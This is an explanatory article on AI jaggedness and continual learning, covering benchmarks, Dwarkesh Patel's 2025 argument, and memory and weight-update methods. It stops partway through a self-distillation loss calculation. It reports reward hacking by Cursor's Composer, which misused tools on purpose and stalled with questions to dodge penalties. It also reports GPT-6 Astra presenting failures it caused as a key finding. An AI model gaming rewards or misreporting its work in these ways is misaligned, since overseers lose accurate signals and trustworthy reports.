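# Whether AI models stay uneven because they cannot learn on the job

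## How language models learn, and what stays fixed after release

A large language model is a program that produces text by calculating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software or browse the web for a user. A company trains a model on a vast body of text and then on practice tasks, and releases it when the results are good enough. In most products the model stops learning at that point, so it has the same stored knowledge when it answers the millionth user as when it answered the first.

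Language models are uneven in ability. A model can complete a research calculation in theoretical physics and then miscount the rings in a picture. In 2025 several commentators and practitioners argued that models stay uneven because they cannot learn on the job as a new employee does. Judging that argument requires knowing what training puts into a model and what happens to the model when people use it.

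### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts certain numbers in the chain, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they store everything it has learned. The model has no separate list of facts or rules that an engineer could open and correct.

Language models can store a great deal of information. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physics, many of which depend on formulas from specialist papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right with internet search and 92% without it. Most agents did almost as well without the internet, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have in effect memorised large parts of the physics literature.

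A language model first learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so the error is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The procedure then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process on more text.

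*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the method on a small example, the puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles that slide around a four-by-four grid. Bhatia invents a language of seventeen tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that marks the puzzle as solved. A "sentence" lists the sixteen squares of the starting board and then names each tile that moves. Bhatia trains a small model to continue such sentences without giving it the rules of the game. Predicting the next token then amounts to choosing the next move, and a model that did so correctly from any starting board could fairly be said to have learned the puzzle.

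After this first stage, a model continues text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses. They adjust the weights by the same kind of arithmetic until the model tends to give similar responses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Here the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that the steps of the successful attempts become more likely. Mathematics problems with known answers suit this well, as does code that must pass a set of tests. The charm of a paragraph does not suit it, because no program can check charm. (Developers do train on people's ratings of responses too, but ratings are slow to collect and raters disagree.)

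Efforts to improve models increasingly focus on refining them after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that two such methods, fine-tuning and RLVR, could make a model more uneven because they push it toward specific goals, while more or different text in the first stage could make it more even. They propose that developers measure these effects, but report no measurements of their own.

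### What happens in use

A model's weights do not change after release, so it is called a frozen model. For a new version, the developer trains a new set of weights, which replaces the old set for everybody.

Only the input changes from one use to the next. A model works from its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. The window can include the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images and web search results. To write a reply, the model runs the contents of the window through its weights, which stay the same throughout, and obtains a probability for each possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the window and runs the calculation again.

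A frozen model can still adapt a good deal within a session. If a user explains that in her firm a "red file" is an invoice more than thirty days late, the model will use the phrase correctly for the rest of the conversation. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its context window without any change to its weights. It can also support more complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, no public instructions for this existed, so the model could not have learned it from a manual during training. By studying the code of two apps made for controlling the keyboard, the model learned to colour the keys and detect joystick movements, and it then wrote six games that ran on the first try. To do this, it combined general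 skill in its weights with the specific information in its context window.

The window has a maximum size, however, and a new session starts with a new one.

### An uneven capability profile

A capability profile is a system's measured levels of ability across many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the tasks: by human mental faculties such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as coding, or by the jobs that people actually give to AI. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives an example of the first, with eight groups of abilities. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape. Memory for facts and concepts, language, and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in every system. Planning a course of action and object permanence, the understanding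 that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, were among the weakest.

An AI model is uneven, or jagged, when its abilities differ widely across tasks. For example, it may do expert work on one task but fail at another that most people find easy. The term "jagged" comes from "jagged frontier", a phrase Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined in 2023. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a term for how AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern people couldn't predict from their own sense of what is difficult.

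People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a human population and call it jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from human ones. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would count as smooth. Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill can often predict similar skills in humans, but not in AI.

How uneven a model looks depends heavily on which tasks are measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on the indices of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On those two subjects alone, GPT-6 Astra would look like a strong model that is slightly better at mathematics.

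GPT-6 Astra did far better on physics problems than on counting objects in pictures. It scored 98% on the physics set, where a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and would take a physicist from a neighbouring field longer. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the model on questions about pictures. Three people had independently answered each question correctly. With three tries per question, GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions, the best result of eight models. One picture contains 106 rings of a given colour, and in an earlier round of the test GPT-6 Astra gave answers of 56, 78 and 121.

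Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered, so the 27.5% figure is not an estimate of how often the model miscounts in ordinary use. The test conditions also differed. The physics agent could write and run scripts, while each counting task consisted of one image and a short question, and the human checkers could zoom in.

A second test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., late November 2026), shows how much of this weakness remains in newer models. It groups elementary tasks into families of four close variants and credits a model with a family only if it gets every variant right in all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, met that standard on 92.4% of families, and Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 73.7%. About three-quarters of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and miscounted objects alone made up 23%. Extra reasoning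 did little to reduce these errors. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 on vision tasks.

People showed the opposite pattern on this exam, doing worst on mathematical tasks and on reasoning and language, and best on vision. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Mitchell's point holds even for nearly identical tasks, since a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail its near-copies. Still, the gap is closing. Accuracy on the vision families rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release with new weights.

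The other persistent weakness is in taste and judgment, and it appears even in tasks close to ones the models do well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's office and graded the output as they would an employee's. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. But when they asked the same model to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, it cluttered the graphic with too much information. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Both models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six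 models, including the two in the title, and none reached the standard for employees.

Mollick came to a similar view of Fable 5.2 by using it. Mollick asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course as an engaging website, and it produced one that was accurate but joyless. After a complaint, it produced a children's game with bells. It fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them unprompted. Mollick was not always sure whether the problem was the model, the instructions or a difference in taste.

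### One correction, two sessions

A memory for corrections ought to help most with faults of this kind. For example, an editor at a trade magazine asks a model on Monday to turn a press release into a news item. The draft is clean but opens with a question, and the editor replies that the magazine never does that. The model rewrites the opening, and the next four items that day all begin with a statement.

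The correction worked because it was in the context window. Each time the model generated the first word of a new item, the editor's sentence was part of the input and made words that begin a question less likely. The correction did not change the model's weights.

On Tuesday the editor opens a new session and pastes in another press release. The context window now holds only the product's standing instructions and that press release. The model is as likely to open with a question as it was before Monday's correction, because its weights haven't changed and the correction isn't in its input. This differs from a person forgetting the rule, since the model never had a lasting record of it.

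The editor can retype the rule every morning. Alternatively, the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, can save the rule in a file and put it back into the context window on Tuesday. The developer can also train the model further to store the preference in its weights. Saving notes and changing weights are the main ways to achieve continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release without losing earlier abilities.

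It is less clear how much this would help with anything beyond rules that fit in a sentence. Fable 5.1 failed to match Epoch's style even when given examples, so remembering those examples perfectly would not have been enough. Nobody has yet said what a model would need to remember to count rings. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning toward its weaknesses until none remained. It remains an open question whether models' abilities are so uneven because their weights are fixed after release, and whether continued learning would make those abilities more even.

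## The 2025 argument, premise by premise

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in two 2025 essays that AI's inability to learn on the job severely limits its usefulness. In both, he was trying to predict how soon AI would take over office work, and he wrote almost nothing about unevenness. The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton and Demis Hassabis described the same limitation that year, but they disagreed about what caused it and how to fix it.

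### A score that stays at five

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June, Patel (2025) described his attempts to use language models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, to pick clips worth posting on social media, and sometimes to write an essay with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and self-contained, with language as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but Patel rated the models 5 out of 10.

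Patel found that score impressive, but it didn't improve with practice. He thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they go. His editors became extremely good by noticing many small things themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked. He could rewrite a model's instructions, but the model improved far less than his employees did.

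Patel illustrates the limits of instructions by imagining a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his scenario, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who must play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student will manage it, however good the notes become. The analogy makes Patel's case look slightly stronger than it is, because playing an instrument takes trained muscles and a trained ear, which are hard to convey in text. By contrast, a magazine's rule against opening with a question fits in one line. Patel's own tasks fall somewhere between the two.

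Patel grants that models adapt within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. But after he rewrites a paragraph from scratch and shows the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good. The model loses this grasp of his style when the session ends. Some software, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, compresses a long session into a summary and continues from there. Patel expects such summaries to work poorly outside software engineering, and he had trouble even within it. Claude Code would often reverse an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

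A developer could also train a model further on a user's tasks. Patel objects that somebody would have to build a separate practice environment for each part of an editor's job, which his editors did not need. Replying to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this an easy-to-use feature. If Greenblatt is right, Patel's score of 5 out of 10 reflects the products of mid-2025 more than a limit of the technology. The score is also only one user's rating of how models did on his own tasks, though Epoch AI's staff judged newer models similarly in 2026.

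Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the podcast that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thinks less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He expects models to do many subtasks tolerably well, but he thinks firms would still need people for the same reason he still hires a person to rewrite his transcripts, which is that a person learns his preferences.

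He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human, for any white-collar work. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel, his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In another reply, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave even odds for the end of 2028, arguing that AI will by then be speeding up AI research.

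### Skills built in one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that developers were in the meantime adding skills to their models one by one, using reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. A supply chain of companies had grown up to build the practice environments, where a model learns, for example, to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

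Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars that developers spend on experts to write questions and example answers. These target the same abilities that models then improve on. In a longer version of the essay, the quotation includes Millidge's conclusion that models "still lack the critical core of learning" that AGI would need.

Patel argues from this that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make all this training pointless, or they won't, which would mean AGI is not near. He points out that people don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work.

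He considers two replies. The first is that the training will produce an AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that an AI researcher does not need to make PowerPoint slides, so developers who train models to make them must expect the models to remain poor at learning on the job.

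The second reply is that building a skill into a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one company or situation.

This concession weakens the first half of the dilemma. If shared skills are worth building in even for a model that can learn, the training isn't pointless, and paying for it is little evidence of what a developer expects. The developer may just want to sell a product that makes slides this year. But the concession does not affect Patel's claim that training in advance cannot cover the particulars of each job.

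He illustrates that claim with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work had lately involved looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he objects that the lab prepares its slides in its own way and the next lab has some other small task, so each would need its own training pipeline, which wouldn't be worth building. A human worker learns such things from a few comments or from experience. Patel says people do a hundred things a day that require judgment, or context they picked up on the job, and that these vary by person and by day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job.

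Patel thought developers would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years.

### Three other accounts of the same lack

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said of models in *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel's interview of October 2025, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He said the models of the time also lacked intelligence, coped badly with input other than text and couldn't operate a computer well, and he guessed that fixing all of this would take about a decade. He compared the context window to what a person accumulates during a day. He suggested that the brain distils some of that into lasting form during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. As a substitute, a model might review what had happened, make practice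 material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of weights kept for one person.

Earlier in the year, Karpathy had proposed a remedy that does not change the model's weights. He suggested that the model write down general strategies for solving problems and read them back later, much as people take notes for themselves. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) quotes the posts, in which he compares a model to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories.

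Wang lists amnesia and "jagged intelligence" as two separate problems in Karpathy's account. Karpathy's 2024 example of jagged intelligence was a leading model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. At the time, he mainly blamed models' poor knowledge of their own abilities. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which he published in December 2025, he instead explained that models "spike" in ability near the subjects where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Neither explanation involves a failure to learn after release.

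One weakness Karpathy described to Patel came from knowing too much. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from start to finish. Coding models helped with the routine parts, since the internet is full of similar code, but they kept misunderstanding the rest. Nanochat trains on eight processors, which must keep their calculations in step. Karpathy had written his own routine for this, but the models kept suggesting the standard tool. He blamed "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things, and he suspects that models might adapt better if they remembered less.

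Practice on nanochat might have taught the models to respect its author's choices, but a new model version can also bring such improvements. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2, also a frozen model, handled the unfamiliar code behind Mollick's keyboard well, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's September 2025 interview, he defines continual learning as "learning during the normal interaction with the world". To do that, a system needs a way to tell whether what it did was right. Sutton says a language model has none, because it learned to imitate what people say and has no goal of its own in the world. He wants agents that pursue a goal and learn from the results for as long as they run, with no separate training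 phase.

Patel disagrees about the starting point. Reflecting later on the interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models would reach AGI first and that the systems those models then built would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

Sutton also explains why training in advance could never be enough. He told Patel that people become useful at work because they encounter their own part of the world, with its particular clients and colleagues, and that nobody could have taught them all of that beforehand. He calls this the big world hypothesis.

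Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed unevenness and continual learning in the same interview, but he did not offer the lack of continual learning as an explanation for uneven performance. In *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025), a December episode of the company's podcast, Hannah Fry asked him why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad make basic mistakes in school mathematics. He gave several reasons. Splitting text into tokens can hide the letters in a word, so a model miscounts them, and the way an image is encoded can also cause errors. Models that take extra time to think don't reliably use it to check their work. He said each of these faults can be fixed, "and then you can see what's left". He brought up learning after release only in answer to the next question, calling it "another critical missing piece". The ability matters a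 great deal to him, and he later told Big Technology that learning is "synonymous with intelligence".

### The reconstructed argument

Patel, Karpathy and Sutton between them supply most of an argument that models stay uneven because they cannot learn on the job. It has five premises, with an interim conclusion after the fourth:

1. Training sets the abilities of a released model.
2. Training covers tasks unevenly, because labs build skills where they can set up practice and score it.
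3. Much of what a job requires appears only on that job.
4. People fill such gaps by practice, and current models do not. *So unevenness persists.*
5. A model that could learn on the job would fill its gaps wherever it worked. *So continual learning would even out the capability profile.*

Patel states the first premise when he tells users of language models that they are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". He also gives its main qualification, that a model can adapt until the session ends. The macrophage story illustrates the third premise, and Sutton's big world hypothesis is a more general version of that premise. Patel argues for the fourth with the saxophone analogy and the comparison with his editors.

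Patel supplies only half of the second premise. He says that labs build skills into models through practice environments, but he concludes that AGI is some way off and doesn't discuss whether the resulting abilities are uneven. The word "spiky" appears in his June essay only because Bricken used it, and Patel disputes Bricken's forecast without discussing the word. Karpathy does connect this kind of training to unevenness. In a 2026 piece that MarketNews reposted, he added a second factor, "training attention", which suggests that models may lag in a subject simply because developers have not concentrated on it.

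The argument depends on this premise. Without it, models might fall short of experienced workers by the same amount in every job. They would lack local knowledge at an accounting firm and a biology lab alike, and their performance would be evenly low.

The fifth premise is also an addition. Patel predicts that models that learn while doing different jobs will be far more valuable, and he imagines one AI that in effect learns every job by combining the lessons of its copies. But a model can become both more valuable and more uneven, for example if it gets twice as good at programming and stays bad at drawing.

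Patel came closest to the subject of unevenness when he told Sutton that all mammals can learn continually but almost none can do difficult mathematics, while the reverse is true of AI. Sutton identified this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for animals are often hard for machines. On this view, the inability to learn continually is itself one of the weaknesses that make a model uneven, so a model that overcame it would be less uneven even if its other abilities stayed the same.

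The interim conclusion that unevenness persists is broader than the premises support. Developers can repair gaps by training new versions, as GPT-6.2 Astra's gains on elementary vision tasks show. Premises 1 to 4 give reason to expect lasting gaps only in what developers cannot see from outside, such as how a particular lab prepares its slides.

These premises don't explain why models miscount rings in a picture. Counting isn't specific to any job, so the third premise doesn't apply. The second doesn't fit well either, because a program could draw endless pictures containing a known number of rings and score the answers automatically. Developers may have given counting little attention, or the problem may be in how models process images, as Hassabis suggested for some errors. Neither explanation has much to do with learning on the job.

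### How the fifth premise can fail

The first four premises are about models that stop learning at release. The fifth is a prediction about models that keep learning, and it could be false even if the other four are true.

Something other than a lack of learning may limit models on most tasks. Greenblatt thought so in 2025, though he allowed that a lack of learning might be the obstacle in Patel's podcast work. He pointed out that coding agents then did worse than people who had only three hours for a task. That example is out of date, but the reasoning still applies. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so when a model does worse than a newcomer, the reason cannot be that it lacks months of experience.

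A model might also learn on the job but pick up the wrong lessons, or none. People often judge for themselves whether a piece of work went well, and Greenblatt counts this among the things models do worse. Fable 5.2, for instance, noticed none of the faults in Mollick's literature website by itself, so if it had been learning from its own judgment, it would have found nothing to correct.

Such a model would learn most where the work provides a clear result, such as when a program passes its tests or crashes. Training before release already works best in those same subjects. The bias in the second premise would then carry over into learning on the job, and the gap between the model's strengths and weaknesses would widen.

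A model that learns a missing skill on the job might also get worse at something else. Sutton told Patel that training a network on something new will often "catastrophically interfere" with what it learned before, and that current methods do little to help a network apply what it learns in one situation to another. Sutton, who has since co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, thinks the interference is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

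Even a model with none of these faults could become more uneven, because it would learn only from the work people gave it. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 at coding, 70 at reviewing contracts, 40 at page layout and 30 at counting objects. Firms use it only for coding and contracts, since it does the rest badly. It learns from this work and forgets nothing, and after a year it scores 97 at coding and 88 at contracts, while its other scores are unchanged. Its average has risen from 57.5 to 63.75, but the gap between its best and worst scores has grown from 60 points to 67. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of all four scores, has risen from about 24 to 29.

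In this example, the first four premises can all be true of the model before it began to learn, and the model improved wherever it worked, yet its profile became less even. If a publisher had instead used the original model for page layout, and its score there had risen from 40 to 75, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 22. The gap between its best and worst scores would have stayed at 60, because it would have had no practice at counting, its weakest skill.

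In his December essay, Patel describes a future that includes "quite specialized" agents, each with the knowledge and skills for its job. Any one of them would become evenly capable only if people gave it work that it does badly, or if what it learned in one job helped with others that it never did.

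## What counts as continual learning, and how each kind works

An agent learns on the job only if something from its earlier work remains to affect its later work. What remains might be a sentence in a file or a small change to billions of weights. These store different kinds of information and require very different amounts of resources.

### An update rule

One rule covers every form of continual learning:

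(θ′, m′) = U(θ, m, e)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and m stands for its stored state, which is anything outside the weights that the system can read later, such as the text in its context window or notes on a disk. New experience, such as a conversation, a user's correction or a program crash, is written as e. The update procedure U takes all three and returns new weights, new stored state or both. A frozen model with no memory between sessions ends up with the same θ and m it started with.

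Continual learning requires both a change to θ or m and an improvement in the agent. An agent that logs every action in a file it never opens changes m, but this doesn't count as learning because the log can't improve what the agent does later.

The change must also last. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses persistence to distinguish learning from extra computation. A model that drafts twenty answers and picks the best may answer better, but it is the same system afterwards unless it saves something from the process. Test-time training, which briefly trains the weights on the task at hand, also doesn't count as learning if the system then discards the new weights.

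Three kinds of learning differ in what persists:

| Kind | What persists | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Notes, files or skills outside the model | Until someone deletes or overwrites them |
| Weight-based | Changed weights | Until later training alters them |

By this test, in-context learning is continual only within a session. This limit would matter little if a session could last as long as a person stays in a job.

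### Six months in one context window

As a model processes text, each layer computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then draws on those tokens' values. The software keeps these numbers in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

Researchers don't fully understand how a model learns from this cache. Karpathy told Patel that the layers may run something like a small training procedure. He recalled an experiment in which a network read the coordinates of points on a line and worked out the line. The researchers found parallels between the network's internal steps and ordinary training.

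The cache takes up a lot of space. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* works out the figure for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and the same dimensions as the earlier Llama 3 70B. It has 80 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 320 kilobytes per token

Training stores far less per token than the cache does. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.075 bits of weight per token. The cache uses 2.6 million bits per token, roughly 35 million times as much.

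Patel put this comparison to Karpathy, who called what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection" and likened the context window to working memory. A model asked about a book often gives a roughly correct answer, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context window.

The ratio compares storage space, though, and is a weak measure of knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which token appeared. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold what the model has computed about the token in context, in a form ready for use. The training figure is an average over a huge, repetitive body of text, and a developer can store much more of a short text by training on it many times.

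Suppose an agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens per working day, somewhat less than a 300-page book. Over six months, or 130 working days, that is 13 million tokens. For comparison, Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) puts the code repository of NumPy, a widely used programming library, at 9.3 million.

At Llama's rate, a cache for 13 million tokens would take 4.3 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 53 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, for a single agent. The model's weights take 140 gigabytes, and all users share them. Newer designs use less memory per token. ByteByteGo's *Why An LLM’s Memory Gets Expensive and How to Fix It* gives about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, six months would still fill more than eleven chips.

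Long contexts also slow a model down. Hazy Research estimates that one H100 running a Llama model with 8 billion weights can produce about 10,000 tokens per second across its users if each has about 1,000 tokens in context. If each has 128,000, the total drops to about 130. Hou and colleagues also point out that a model's attention to a long text varies with position, so it may not make good use of everything in its context.

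If the agent instead trained on its six months of work and kept only 0.075 bits per token, the whole period would leave about 120 kilobytes in the weights, less than the cache needs for one token. Holding everything in context therefore takes too much memory to be practical, while training at this average rate keeps too little to recall details such as how one client likes her invoices. Storing the plain text is easy, since 13 million tokens take up only about 50 megabytes. It is harder to choose what the model should have in its context or weights when the next task arrives.

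The simplest way to choose what stays in the context window is compaction, which Claude Code uses. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces its contents with a summary. OpenAI (2026) now handles this for developers who build agents with its Agents API. Another option is to prune the context by fixed rules, which is one of the strategies *LOCA-bench* (2026) compares. A third method, Context-Folding, trains the agent to choose what to keep. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the agent opens a side branch for each subtask and afterwards keeps only a short summary of it, which makes its active context about ten times smaller.

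All of these discard information before anyone knows what later work will need, as Patel found when Claude Code undid his optimisation.

### Notes and playbooks

Storage-based learning keeps selected material outside the context window. The harness gives the agent tools to create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. After a task, the agent writes down what it expects to need later. The harness loads the file at the start of a later session, or the agent searches it for the relevant part.

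The files can hold skills and instructions as well as facts. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes working code for each new skill and saves it in a library, so that later skills can build on earlier ones. An agent can also revise its own standing instructions. Hou and colleagues count all of these as part of the harness, because the model's weights stay the same.

Notes can get worse as an agent edits them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes (the m in the update rule) after each task, on a test using everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

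Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewriting with small edits to a playbook, a long list of separate entries. One copy of the model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A second copy draws lessons from the attempt's successes and mistakes. A third copy turns the lessons into short entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the list. Each entry records how often it has helped or done harm, and a further step removes near-duplicates. Since no step rewrites the whole list, a bad edit affects only a few entries.

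The agent can draw lessons from the results of its work, such as an error message, so it doesn't need an answer key. But the same model that did the work has to interpret those results correctly. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much agents with notes improve in practice.

Even a well-edited note takes up room in the context window each time the agent uses it, and it can hold only what someone can put into words or code. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a more speculative objection, that learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

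### Training on records and outcomes

The most direct way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on records of past work. A developer collects finished tasks, removes the bad ones and trains the model on the rest. In the magazine example, the records would be press releases paired with the news items the editor approved. To reduce the computing needed, the developer can keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones.

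The model copies the records, so it can also learn to leave out what they leave out. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested this with Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it on medical questions and answers with no reasoning. Its responses became 29% shorter, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

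Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a score for what happened. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses it to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

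0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p, the probability that the user will accept it, is above 25%. The model isn't given p during training, so it has to learn the signs that a user will accept.

This calculation works only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. In September 2025, one cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

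Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests that the new version is no worse. In a comparison with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

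These gains are small, and getting them required close supervision. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which its model, Composer, used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to misuse a tool on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both habits and changed the rewards. An agent that updated itself in an office would also need someone or something to notice such habits and correct the rewards.

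### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is meant to combine the speed of learning in context with the permanence of learning in weights. It uses one model in two roles. The "student" gets only a request, while the "teacher" gets the same request and an example of a good response. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's, until the student behaves as if it had been given the example.

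For each request, the student first writes a response of its own. The teacher does not write one, but goes through the student's response and calculates how likely it would have made each token. The training procedure then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues define the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, as follows (with the notation slightly simplified):

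L(θ) = E[ log π(y | x; θ) − log π(y | x, c; φ) ], with y drawn from π(· | x; θ)

- x is the request, such as a press release to turn into a news item.
- c is the demonstration, here a good news item written from that press release.
- y is the response that the student writes after seeing x alone.
- π(y | x; θ) is the probability of y given x, for a model with weights θ. These are the student's weights, which training changes.
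- π(y | x, c; φ) is the probability of the same y when the model also sees c. The teacher's weights, φ (phi), are a running average of the student's, and each training step treats them as fixed.
- E is the average over many responses from the student.

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they match.

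Suppose the student opens 40% of its news items with a question, but only 5% when it has the magazine's own item in view. Counting only that choice, the loss is:

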